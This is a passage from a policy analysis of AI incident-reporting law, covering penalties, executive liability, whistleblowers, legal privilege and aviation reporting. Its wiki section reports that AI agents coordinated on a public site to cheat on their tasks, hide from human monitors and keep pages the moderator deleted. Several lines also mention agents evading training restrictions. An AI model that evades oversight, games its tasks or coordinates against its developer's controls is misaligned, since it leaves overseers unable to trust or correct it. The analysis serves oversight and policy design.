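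The model has the uncomfortable implication that a penalty high enough to make companies report the breaches they know about falls only on companies that didn't know they had one. Suppose 100 companies each have a breach, 80 detect it and 20 miss it, and the authority inspects one in five of the companies that stay silent. If the penalty is too low, nobody reports, and the inspectors find 20 breaches. They punish 16 companies that hid a breach and four that were unaware of one. If the penalty is high enough, the 80 companies that detected a breach report it, and the inspectors find and punish four of the 20 that missed theirs.

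An authority would do better to set a moderate penalty for failing to look properly for incidents, and a much heavier one for proven concealment, than to punish only companies that knew. Punishing only those companies would be fairer, but it would reward companies for not looking. The European rule for general-purpose models allows something like the two-level approach, because the Commission can fine negligent companies as well as dishonest ones.

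The approach depends on whether investigators can establish who knew what. The model probably underestimates how easily they could do this at AI developers, where employees discuss incidents in writing. In the Cruise case, messages showed almost to the minute when engineers learned that the car had dragged a pedestrian. But heavy penalties for knowing about an incident could teach employees to stop writing things down.

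The model is too optimistic in assuming that inspectors find every hidden incident. Anthropic's first search of its test records, for example, missed a break-in. If inspections find only half of the hidden incidents, the authority must inspect twice as many companies to get the same effect. But there are far fewer frontier developers than German firms, and a regulator with enough skilled staff could inspect every frontier developer each year. California's law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so discovery there depends mostly on victims, journalists and employees.

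Laube and Böhme conclude that compulsory reporting benefits society only if breaches spread easily between companies, reporting is cheap, detection is good, and the authority turns reports into useful warnings. They acknowledge that there was little evidence that reports lead to useful warnings.

### Four kinds of personal liability

People often discuss personal liability as a single thing, but an executive can be liable for quite different acts. In the earlier clinic example, where an AI agent doubled a patient's dose, an executive might face:

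- Liability for the harm: the patient sues the executive for carelessly approving an unsafe agent.
- Liability for lateness: the executive was responsible for reporting the overdose and missed the deadline.
- Liability for a false statement: the executive reports on time but writes that the agent was not involved, knowing that it was.
- Liability for obstruction: a regulator starts to investigate, and the executive hides or deletes the logs.

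Unlike laws on false statements or obstruction, liability for late reporting can punish an honest executive who was slow because they were trying to establish the facts.

### Would personal liability speed up reporting?

The case for personal liability begins with the fact that shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who chose to keep quiet may have received a bonus and left. Suppose reporting would cost that manager a $200,000 bonus, and discovery is 20% likely. By the same formula, reporting becomes the better choice only if the manager expects a personal penalty of more than $800,000 if discovered. A fine on the company may not affect the manager's decision.

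The argument works only if the person facing liability knows about the incident. Critics reply that executives will avoid learning about incidents. A manager can tell staff to report only "confirmed" incidents to management, and can then truthfully deny knowing about any others.

There is some theoretical evidence against this objection at company level. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models spending on detecting breaches separately from spending on preventing them. In that model, companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, which makes sense if the authority also penalises companies for not knowing about breaches. The result doesn't show what an individual manager will do, because the law rarely punishes managers for what they failed to find out.

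American food and drug law is an exception. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. Executives under such a rule gain much less by staying ignorant, but they also risk a criminal record for a subordinate's mistake. That risk is hard to justify when nobody yet knows how to monitor AI agents reliably.

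Personal liability must fall on someone with the power to get a report sent. A company can get around this requirement by naming a middle manager as the responsible officer while the chief executive makes the decisions. Junior staff are also easier to blame, because their names are on the forms. The paralegal who wrote Cruise's first report didn't know that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and punishing him would not have taught his superiors anything.

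For penalties to speed up reporting, self-interest must also be the cause of the delay, and often it isn't. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the false tip for most of the time before the company told the Philadelphia police about it, so the threat of punishment could have done little unless it had made someone search the logs sooner.

Finally, reporting must be the easiest way for a manager who fears punishment to avoid it. The manager might instead leave the decision to lawyers. Lawyers know the deadline, but their caution can delay a report if the reporting period starts only after a formal decision about the incident.

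A manager can also report everything, which is the safest course if the law punishes missing reports but not useless ones. FDA officials cited fear of liability as one reason for the flood of uninformative reports from drug trials. Fines for excessive reporting would scare people into reporting too little, so a clearer definition of what to report is the better remedy.

### The cases against individuals

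#### Joseph Sullivan of Uber

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating a 2014 data breach at the company. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the FTC under oath, he learned that hackers had broken in again and copied the records of about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. New management disclosed the breach a year later.

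In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, or concealing a serious crime. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Uber had already paid $148 million to settle with the American states.

The case fits the argument for personal liability fairly well, since Sullivan knew about the breach and was senior enough to push for disclosure. But prosecutors didn't charge him with missing a deadline. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation that was already open, so they couldn't have brought it against a security chief whose company wasn't under investigation. They also didn't charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, although Sullivan had told him about the breach.

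#### Timothy Brown of SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's weak security before the attack on its software and about the attack itself. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims. He dismissed those about the company's first filings after the attack because he found that the claims relied on hindsight, but he let the SEC continue with claims about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

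The dispute was about false statements, and Brown was never charged with reporting late. The judge's ruling should reassure anyone who has to write a first report, because it protected an early account that later proved incomplete. But the ruling took nine months, and Brown spent two years as a defendant. The prospect of a long case may make security chiefs more careful about what they write, even if they expect to win.

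#### The Olympus executive

The clearest case of missing reports involves Olympus, which makes duodenoscopes, flexible tubes with cameras that doctors pass down a patient's throat. In 2012 and 2013, the company failed to send the FDA required information about infections in Europe linked to one model. American hospitals continued to use that model, and several had outbreaks. Hisao Yabe was the senior manager responsible for regulatory reporting at Olympus's medical division in Japan.

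In December 2018 Yabe pleaded guilty to shipping misbranded devices, a charge that covers devices whose maker hasn't filed the required reports. Olympus also pleaded guilty and paid $85 million, more than twice the penalty under the formula in the $10 million example.

Yabe had direct responsibility for the reports, and earlier reports might have protected patients, so personal liability looks most reasonable in a case like this. But his conviction came more than five years after the missed reports, and a distant threat has less influence on a manager with a deadline this week. The conviction also didn't end late reporting in the industry, since the BMJ study found many late device reports after it. The study has no figures from before the conviction, so punctuality may have improved somewhat.

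#### A named officer for drug safety

EU drug law makes one person responsible before anything goes wrong. Every company licensed to sell a medicine must have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", who must live and work in the EU and maintain the system for collecting reports. The company must give this person enough authority to influence the system, which makes it harder to appoint a powerless scapegoat. National law largely determines whether this person can be punished, while the EU's own fines fall on the company.

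Naming an officer responsible for reporting gives inspectors someone to question, but an officer can't report information that never reaches them. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that inspectors had found about 80,000 reports at Roche that nobody had assessed for possible adverse drug reactions. A support programme for American patients had collected them, and 15,161 concerned deaths. Roche had the required officer throughout the later years of the programme, but the reports had not reached its drug-safety system.

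#### Managers under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires managers of companies that run essential services to approve and oversee the company's security measures and to take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures. That provision doesn't mention incident reports, but a separate one requires states to be able to hold people who run an essential company liable for failing to ensure that it complies with the whole directive, including the 24-hour reporting deadline. In serious cases, authorities can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive.

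The vendor Cyberwerksuite argues on its blog that a European security chief who agrees with management not to report a significant incident would probably commit at least an administrative offence. That goes further than the directive, which leaves the details to national law. Many states passed those laws late, so there is little evidence yet on whether managers report faster.

To reduce the cost of reporting, NIS2 also bars member states from increasing a company's liability merely because it sent a notification. In the formula, this lowers *L* and therefore the penalty needed. If *L* falls from $10 million to $5 million, the penalty needed at a 20% chance of discovery falls from $40 million to $20 million.

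### What security chiefs say about it

Most surveys on personal liability come from companies that sell security products, which have an interest in making the job sound dangerous.

- Proofpoint's 2024 survey of 1,600 chief security officers found that 66% were concerned about personal, financial and legal liability, up from 62% a year earlier.
- BlackFog's 2024 survey asked 400 people with responsibility for security in Britain and the United States. Seventy per cent said that stories about personal liability had worsened their opinion of the chief security officer's job, and 34% saw a no-win situation in which reporting failures brought trouble at work and silence brought prosecution.
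- Bitdefender's 2023 survey of about 400 IT and security professionals found that 42% had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it. About 30% had done so.
- Splunk's 2025 survey found that 21% of chief security officers had come under pressure not to report a compliance problem.

None of these surveys measured whether fear of prosecution made anyone report sooner. The Bitdefender and Splunk figures are the most useful here because they suggest that the pressure to stay quiet often comes from superiors. The share of respondents told to keep quiet rose to 58% in Bitdefender's 2025 survey, but that survey covered a different set of countries. The rise is therefore weak evidence, though it doesn't support the idea that Sullivan's conviction ended the pressure. A law that punishes the security chief but not the executive who ordered the silence may leave the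 security chief afraid of both prosecution and the executive.

### AI laws rarely reach individuals

California, New York and Illinois fine only the large developer for a missing report, and their laws name no responsible officer and set no penalty for executives. New York's legislators also made clear, as IRMI notes, that injured people can't sue under the RAISE Act, so only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. The AI Act's fines fall on providers and other operators, which are nearly always companies, though member states could add penalties for individuals under their own laws.

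Federal bills have also mostly targeted companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system outside a federal testing programme. It contains no separate penalty for executives. The GUARD Act, introduced the following month, includes criminal fines that could apply to individuals, but these are for offering chatbots that sexually exploit minors or encourage them to harm themselves, not for late reporting.

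Under general criminal law, anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency about a matter it handles can face prosecution, whether or not an AI law mentions it. But reports under SB 53 go to a state office, and that law's own ban on misleading statements applies only to developers. The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, which sensibly protects early reports.

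For a first AI law, it seems reasonable to punish individuals for lying or concealment, and to fine only the company when a report is late through an honest mistake. The definition of a critical safety incident is still so uncertain that a careful executive could miss a deadline without realising one applied.

### How whistleblower protection changes the calculation

Employees can make concealment riskier without any increase in fines. Suppose that ten employees know about a hidden incident and that each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authority. The chance that at least one tells is about 40%. Combined with the authority's own 20% chance of finding out, the probability of discovery is about 52%. The penalty needed in the $10 million example then falls from $40 million to about $9 million.

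Real employees influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A company can also respond by telling fewer people about an incident, which would slow the repair. But the example shows why protecting ten frightened engineers might achieve as much as quadrupling a fine. Even then, California's $1 million maximum fine would not be enough by itself.

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the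 developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It does not cover an engineer in the sales team who happens to discover a hidden incident. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards.

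SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any job who report a violation of the law. Failing to report a critical safety incident is such a violation, so the sales engineer would still have some protection. The narrow definition matters more when a company has done something dangerous but legal, such as not disclosing a near miss.

Large developers must also give these safety employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and share the concerns with directors at least every quarter, except with any director the employee has accused. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim nobody told them. But California's reporting deadline is 15 days, so directors who are updated only quarterly could first read about an incident long after the report was due.

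New York's legislators removed a section from the RAISE Act that would have protected whistleblowers who were employees, contractors or company officers, so whistleblowers there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois and Connecticut have adopted protections close to California's. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect people in any state who report AI security weaknesses or violations of federal law.

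European law protects a wider group of whistleblowers than SB 53 does. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and the staff of suppliers. This could matter in cases like Anthropic's, where an outside partner built the test environments with the open internet connection. The partner's engineers might be the first to notice such a problem, but SB 53's special protection probably wouldn't cover them because they don't work for the developer.

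## Investigations kept off the record

Whistleblowers can tell an authority only what they know, and a company can investigate an incident in ways that leave very few people knowing much. Off-record investigations, whose findings stay out of the files that a regulator or auditor can obtain, differ a good deal in their effects. In the clinic example, where an AI agent doubled a patient's dose, one could take any of these forms:

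- Informal inquiry: the engineer who reads the monitor's flag phones two colleagues and asks them to look at the logs before anyone opens an incident ticket. If they decide the agent wasn't to blame, the company has no file on the event.
- Privileged inquiry: the company's lawyers hire a specialist to find the cause, and the specialist answers to them. Somebody now has a full set of findings, but the company can refuse to hand them over.
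- Protected reporting: the engineer describes the event to a public body that has promised not to punish her or reveal her name.

An informal inquiry can delay the first report, because nobody has yet decided that there is an incident to report. Lawyers usually get involved after that decision, so legal privilege does more damage to the follow-up report, which is supposed to explain the cause, than to the first. Protected reporting keeps an event off the enforcement record but still gives the authorities the facts.

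Every company needs some informal inquiry, because engineers routinely look into odd log entries and most turn out to be harmless. Informal inquiry becomes a problem when someone avoids opening a ticket because it would start the countdown to the reporting deadline.

### How legal privilege works

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes in detail the two main protections in American law. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with an outside expert the lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity covers documents prepared in reasonable anticipation of a lawsuit.

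Neither protects the underlying facts. If the specialist writes to the lawyers that the agent doubled the dose, the company can withhold the memo, but it can't leave the doubled dose out of a report that the law requires. Anyone with the power to demand the logs can still get them. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 American states demanded that evidence be preserved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Privilege mainly hides the analysis of why the controls failed and who should have noticed, which a regulator would struggle to rebuild from raw logs.

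Routine work gets little protection from disclosure. After a data breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from the two previous years. The court didn't allow this, because Premera carried out such audits as a normal part of its business, and putting lawyers in charge of them didn't change that. By the same reasoning, an AI developer probably couldn't hide its ordinary safety tests by sending them through the legal department.

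A company can also lose privilege by sharing a document. Courts disagree about whether a company that shows a privileged report to a regulator can still withhold it from people who are suing. This gives lawyers a defensible reason to tell regulators as little as possible in writing. Congress removed that reason in CIRCIA, which provides that filing a report does not waive privilege. Legislators could copy that clause into AI laws with no obvious downside.

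### What lawyers do to an investigation

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about how companies respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often:

- tell the forensic firm not to recommend improvements
- restrict direct contact between the firm and the client
- insist on a firm that doesn't know the client's network well
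- let only a few employees see the conclusions
- refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing

Each of these makes sense for winning a privilege dispute, because recommendations look like business advice and a firm that already works for the client looks like an ordinary supplier. But recommendations are also what the engineers need most. In the clinic example, the specialist might tell the lawyers by phone that the agent had misread a unit of measurement, while the engineer responsible for the agent might hear only that "dose checking needs attention".

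Law firms increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. A regulator can still demand to know what caused the incident, but the employee who answers will have to rely on what other people remember.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, combined 69 interviews with data on commercial relationships and tested the findings in an online workshop. It also reports that the contractual and communication steps lawyers take slow the response. This is a concern for staged reporting, because the follow-up report depends on someone having found the cause by the time it is due.

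Lawyers run a large share of these investigations. According to figures cited by Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 cyber incidents in 2018, and outside counsel directed 49% of the security company CrowdStrike's investigations in 2020.

Interviews can't show how often companies skip the written report, or whether those that do suffer more attacks later. Some interviewees also have a grievance against the lawyers involved. One investigator complained of dealing with a corporate lawyer who specialised in real estate and didn't understand what was going on. But the complaint about unwritten reports is unlikely to be just professional jealousy, because some articles written for lawyers had openly recommended leaving reports unwritten.

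### Capital One, Optus and Medibank

Companies that claim privilege for a forensic report often lose. In 2019 an intruder stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the law firm then signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security company, which would investigate at the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report covered the timeline, the controls that had failed and the steps needed to fix them.

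Capital One's customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, so the court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that the report served business purposes.

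Two Australian companies lost similar disputes over Deloitte's reviews of their data breaches. Australian law treats a document as privileged only if its dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation. Optus hired Deloitte after hackers took data on almost ten million of its customers in September 2022. When Optus announced the review, its chief executive presented it as a way to understand the attack and prevent another. The Federal Court rejected Optus's claim in November 2023, and Optus lost its appeal in May 2024. In March 2025 the same court rejected a claim by the health insurer Medibank over Deloitte's reports on its own 2022 breach. Medibank had wanted the reports for several purposes, including satisfying the financial regulator. The judge accepted privilege for some work by other specialists.

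All these disputes were with customers, and Capital One's regulators had already read the Mandiant report. The rulings could still weaken oversight, because a cautious lawyer will conclude from them that fewer people should read an investigation's findings, or that nobody should write them down. Capital One lost partly because dozens of employees had read the report, and Optus lost partly because it had told the public that it wanted to learn from the attack. The credit agency Experian had kept its report confidential in an earlier case, in which the investigators sent it to outside lawyers and the company's own response team received only a redacted version.

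Some lawyers still suggest the arrangement that failed in Virginia. In advice carried by Mondaq in June 2026, a law firm suggested hiring forensic investigators through counsel under a three-party agreement to help preserve privilege.

### The case for privilege

Lawyers defend privilege by arguing that people won't speak candidly to them without it. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the tax authorities wanted a drug company's records of its lawyers' interviews with employees about suspected bribes abroad. The Supreme Court refused to make the company hand them over, reasoning that lawyers can't advise a company properly unless its employees tell them what happened. The government could still question the employees itself.

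The argument for confidential investigations has some merit for AI incidents. An engineer who switched off a monitor to finish a test sooner may admit it to a lawyer but not write it in a shared incident channel. A confidential interview could let the company learn this on day 2 and file an accurate report on day 3, instead of unknowingly filing a false one.

But the privilege belongs to the company. If the company later decides to cooperate with prosecutors, it can give them the engineer's words without her consent. In the Cruise case, prosecutors saw some privileged documents. Lawyers are supposed to warn employees before an interview that the company can do this. Although privilege gives the company a good reason to ask hard questions, an engineer who understands the warning has no strong reason to confess.

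Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigations confidential without relying on lawyers. Materials from an incident response would have their own confidentiality protection, whoever directs the work, and in return companies would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then run the investigation and keep written records. The list of required disclosures would be difficult to draw up, because companies could hide any analysis left off it more easily than they can today.

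### Protected reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood the approach instructions. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

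A pilot who breaks a rule has ten days to report it to NASA, counted from the violation or from when the pilot knew or should have known of it. NASA removes the names before sharing anything and returns a dated slip to the pilot as proof. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, or any pilot the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

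The ten-day deadline works differently from those in AI laws, because a pilot who misses it commits no offence and only loses the protection. Without that protection, the pilot could lose their licence. Pilots therefore have no reason to delay deciding that something has happened, since an early decision does them no harm.

European Union aviation law requires people to report safety events and protects those who do. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and others in listed roles must report certain events within 72 hours of learning of them, and their organisation has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The duty covers events that could have endangered an aircraft, so it includes near misses. If the organisation finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, normally, final results within three months.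 Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and member states may not prosecute unintentional breaches that they learn of only through a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law takes precedence over them.

#### Denmark's reform

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for the mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2001 Denmark's parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential. Controllers who reported within 72 hours were safe from punishment, except after accidents, deliberate acts or gross negligence. The law also made it an offence to fail to report or to leak a report.

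Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying can't have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must come from controllers reporting events they would previously have kept to themselves.

Parliament introduced immunity, secrecy and a penalty for not reporting at the same time, so the figures don't show which of them raised the number of reports. A count of reports also doesn't measure how useful they were, as the many uninformative reports from American drug trials show. But the Danish reform is strong evidence that a 72-hour deadline, which is short by the standards of AI law, did not stop controllers from reporting freely.

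### Would protection work for AI?

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis has proposed separating the reporting of AI incidents from liability for them. Legislators could do this by barring claimants from using a report as proof of fault but letting them prove the same facts from the logs. A patient harmed by the prescribing agent could still sue, but she would have to find out about the agent some other way. That is a real drawback if the confidential report is the only description of what the agent did.

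The guidelines for India's national AI incident database attach no penalty to reporting, but the country's cyber agency separately enforces a six-hour reporting limit for cyber incidents, with punishment for those who ignore it. A company that reports an AI-assisted intrusion to the database three weeks later may be admitting that it missed the six-hour limit, so the promise of no penalty depends on keeping database reports from the cyber agency.

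Aviation's results may not carry over to AI. A waiver is worth having only if the authority might otherwise find out about the incident. Other crews, controllers and radar often record a pilot's mistake, whereas an AI developer may hold the only logs. Suppose the authority has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident and the fine is $1 million, the maximum in California. Waiving the fine is then worth $200,000 on average to the developer. That might persuade a developer to report a minor incident, but not one that would cost it $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers.

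NASA's scheme protects pilots rather than airlines, and an engineer who fears dismissal may value immunity far more than her employer values $200,000. A NASA-style office for AI would therefore be most useful to staff who notice something odd and don't know whether it counts as an incident. It would need a rule for cases where an engineer reports a danger that the company hasn't, because passing the warning on might let the company work out who reported it.

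### OpenAI's agents and the German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board to share ways of cheating on their assigned tasks and hiding from human monitors. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

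Outsiders made the incident public. In late August, a group called the Nightingale Collective came across the messages while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents, and that about half of the agents used names suggesting a link to OpenAI. Other accounts put the number of posts at 17,000 or 18,000.

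The dates up to June in the table come from the researchers' reconstruction, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first probe a wiki. |
| 24 May | Agents first succeed in writing to DseWiki. |
| 16–22 June | Activity peaks. The moderator deletes pages, and agents create backups. |
| 21–22 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appear on the site. The agents' activity dies out. |
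| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, without the wiki. |
| 31 August | OpenAI answers questions from Congress, again without describing the wiki. |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish. |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the incident. |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has received a report from OpenAI. |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such events. |

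#### When OpenAI knew

The visits on 21 and 22 June are the best evidence that somebody at OpenAI had found the message board. The agents stopped at about the same time, and the researchers infer that employees shut them down. That seems likely, though server logs can't show how much the visitors understood or whom they told.

Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters a less precise date, saying OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before 4 September. Both accounts could be right if a few engineers dealt with the problem in June and the company's leaders did not hear of it until August. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders handled the July outage without knowing what another team had seen in May.

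OpenAI issued a statement on 5 September but did not say what it had known or when, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company also did not immediately answer a request to explain why it had waited.

Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI on 2 September that it had mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote of its reply to Congress but declined to describe them or say how many there were. The public learned about one of these activities two days later.

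OpenAI defended leaving the wiki out of its report on the Hugging Face breach by saying the two were unrelated. A report on one incident needn't list every other, but the August report already included some earlier history, describing how agents evaded restrictions during training in May and June. The congressman had also asked directly about other cases.

#### Was it an off-record investigation?

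Four people told Reuters that some investigators inside OpenAI had wanted to look more widely at such activity and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Outsiders can't determine which account is correct. Nothing published shows that OpenAI claimed privilege over its findings, and its staff had no protected scheme to use.

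The episode fits informal inquiry best, but it also exposes a weakness in the definition, because a file that a regulator could obtain is still off the record in practice if the regulator has never heard of it. OpenAI may well have had a careful internal file on the wiki, and an attorney general with a subpoena could perhaps have obtained it, but nobody outside the company knew to ask.

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach wouldn't have found the activity on the wiki either, because the period it covered began on 26 June, four days after that activity died out.

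The outside researchers could reconstruct the episode because the agents had left their messages on a public website that keeps its old pages. If the agents had used a private server, the researchers would have had no messages to work from. Other such episodes may have left no public trace. Blumenthal (2026) cites a Time magazine quote from an OpenAI employee, who said of the Hugging Face breach that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

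#### Calling it research

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions), similar to others it had already shared, and had handled the Hugging Face incident under traditional security incident procedures.

Whether something is labelled a security incident or a research finding determines who receives the information and when. A security incident normally gets a ticket, a person in charge, a list of those affected and a lawyer who checks the reporting deadlines. A research finding goes to researchers, who will want to understand it properly before publishing. That may take months, and they may reasonably decide that it isn't interesting enough to publish.

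The Next Web accepts OpenAI's distinction as real, since the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for a third party and the wiki looked to the company like a research finding. I find this too generous, because DseWiki also belonged to somebody else. Its moderator spent part of June deleting pages while agents worked to preserve them, and the researchers found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputes.

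The better argument for OpenAI is the one in its statement, that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation and use. That is largely true. The breach definition in SB 53 wouldn't have covered the wiki, because nobody was hurt and the agents' messages were far from catastrophic.

The researchers say the agents had been assigned to look things up on the web. The wiki suggested that agents might coordinate against their developer's restrictions even while doing harmless work, whereas people could attribute the Hugging Face breach to models going too far with hacking they had been asked to do. Members of Congress did not have this information when they sent OpenAI their questions on 10 August, though some OpenAI employees had probably had it since June.

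Widening the law wouldn't necessarily fix this. Even under the wording OpenAI itself proposed for SB 53, the company could argue that most of the messages bypassed no security controls, because anyone may edit an open wiki. A reporting requirement triggered by actions the developer had not authorised would work better, because OpenAI had surely not authorised its agents to write thousands of messages on a stranger's website. That requirement would apply whether or not the company called the event research.

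OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The voluntary framework gives the company a regular way to publish research findings, which it lacked before, but the company still decides what to include.

#### The report to Brussels

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report on the hijacked German wiki. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" but wouldn't say when this one had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls the timing "the whole question", since Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports without undue delay.

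The filing date alone wouldn't show whether a report was on time. A report sent on 1 September would be on time if OpenAI had become aware of the incident in late August, but badly late if it had known since June. A 15-day deadline under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, would have expired on 7 July if counted from 22 June, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

It is also unclear whether any deadline applied. The wiki fits poorly into both the Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches and its 15-day category for serious harm, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the models that wrote the messages were on the market. If the company reported the event without a clear duty to do so, it deserves some credit. American officials had only a footnote, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

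### Do short deadlines push inquiries off the record?

Short reporting deadlines may discourage companies from putting early investigations in writing. If a company must report an incident within 72 hours of opening a ticket, its managers have a reason to ask more questions before anyone opens one. If the first report could later be used in a lawsuit, they also have a reason to call lawyers on the first day instead of the tenth. A longer deadline would let engineers establish the facts in writing before either concern became pressing.

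The evidence that reporting deadlines lead companies to keep investigations off the record is thin, and some contradicts it. Fear of litigation explains the practice better. Schwarcz and colleagues trace the lawyers' role to the cost of lawsuits over stolen personal data, and to insurers who wanted lawyers involved early to limit that cost. Most American state breach laws at the time gave companies weeks to report or set no fixed limit. The lawyers kept control when ransomware became the main threat, even though many ransomware attacks require no notification.

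OpenAI handled the wiki incident quietly when no American deadline was in force, so a short deadline can't have been the reason. Danish air traffic controllers began reporting in large numbers under a 72-hour limit once they no longer feared punishment. A short deadline probably does some harm when a report exposes the company to heavy losses and the deadline starts only after the company's own decision. The harm should shrink if reporting is protected or if the trigger doesn't depend on a decision.

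Forensic firms could help test whether reporting deadlines lead companies to keep investigations off the record, because they work for clients under different rules and know who directed each investigation. Once CISA's 72-hour rule takes effect, they could compare investigations from before and after it. Suppose lawyers direct 50% of investigations today, both at companies the rule will cover and at similar companies it won't. If the share two years after the rule takes effect is 65% at covered companies and 55% at the others, the rule might account for about ten points of the 15-point rise at covered companies. The firms could compare the share of investigations that end without a written report in the same way. These comparisons would be misleading if covered companies also faced more lawsuits over the same period.

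Informal inquiries are harder to count. For every incident, a regulator could ask the developer when an employee first mentioned it in writing and when the company opened a ticket. Ordinary messages between engineers usually aren't privileged, so the first date should be available. If the gap between the dates widens after New York's 72-hour limit begins in January 2027, or if tickets start to appear only on the day the lawyers reach their decision, the deadline is probably leading companies to investigate off the record.

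If the developer never opens a ticket for an event, the event has no second date, so the regulator would also need to randomly sample what the developer files as research findings and check how many describe something that happened on someone else's computers.

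## What auditors learn and when they can disclose it

An outside auditor could help a regulator find incidents that a company never reported, but the law does little to connect audits with incident reporting. No AI law covered here automatically gives auditors the incident reports that a company files. An auditor who discovers an unreported incident has usually promised the company not to tell anyone.

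### What the report forms ask for

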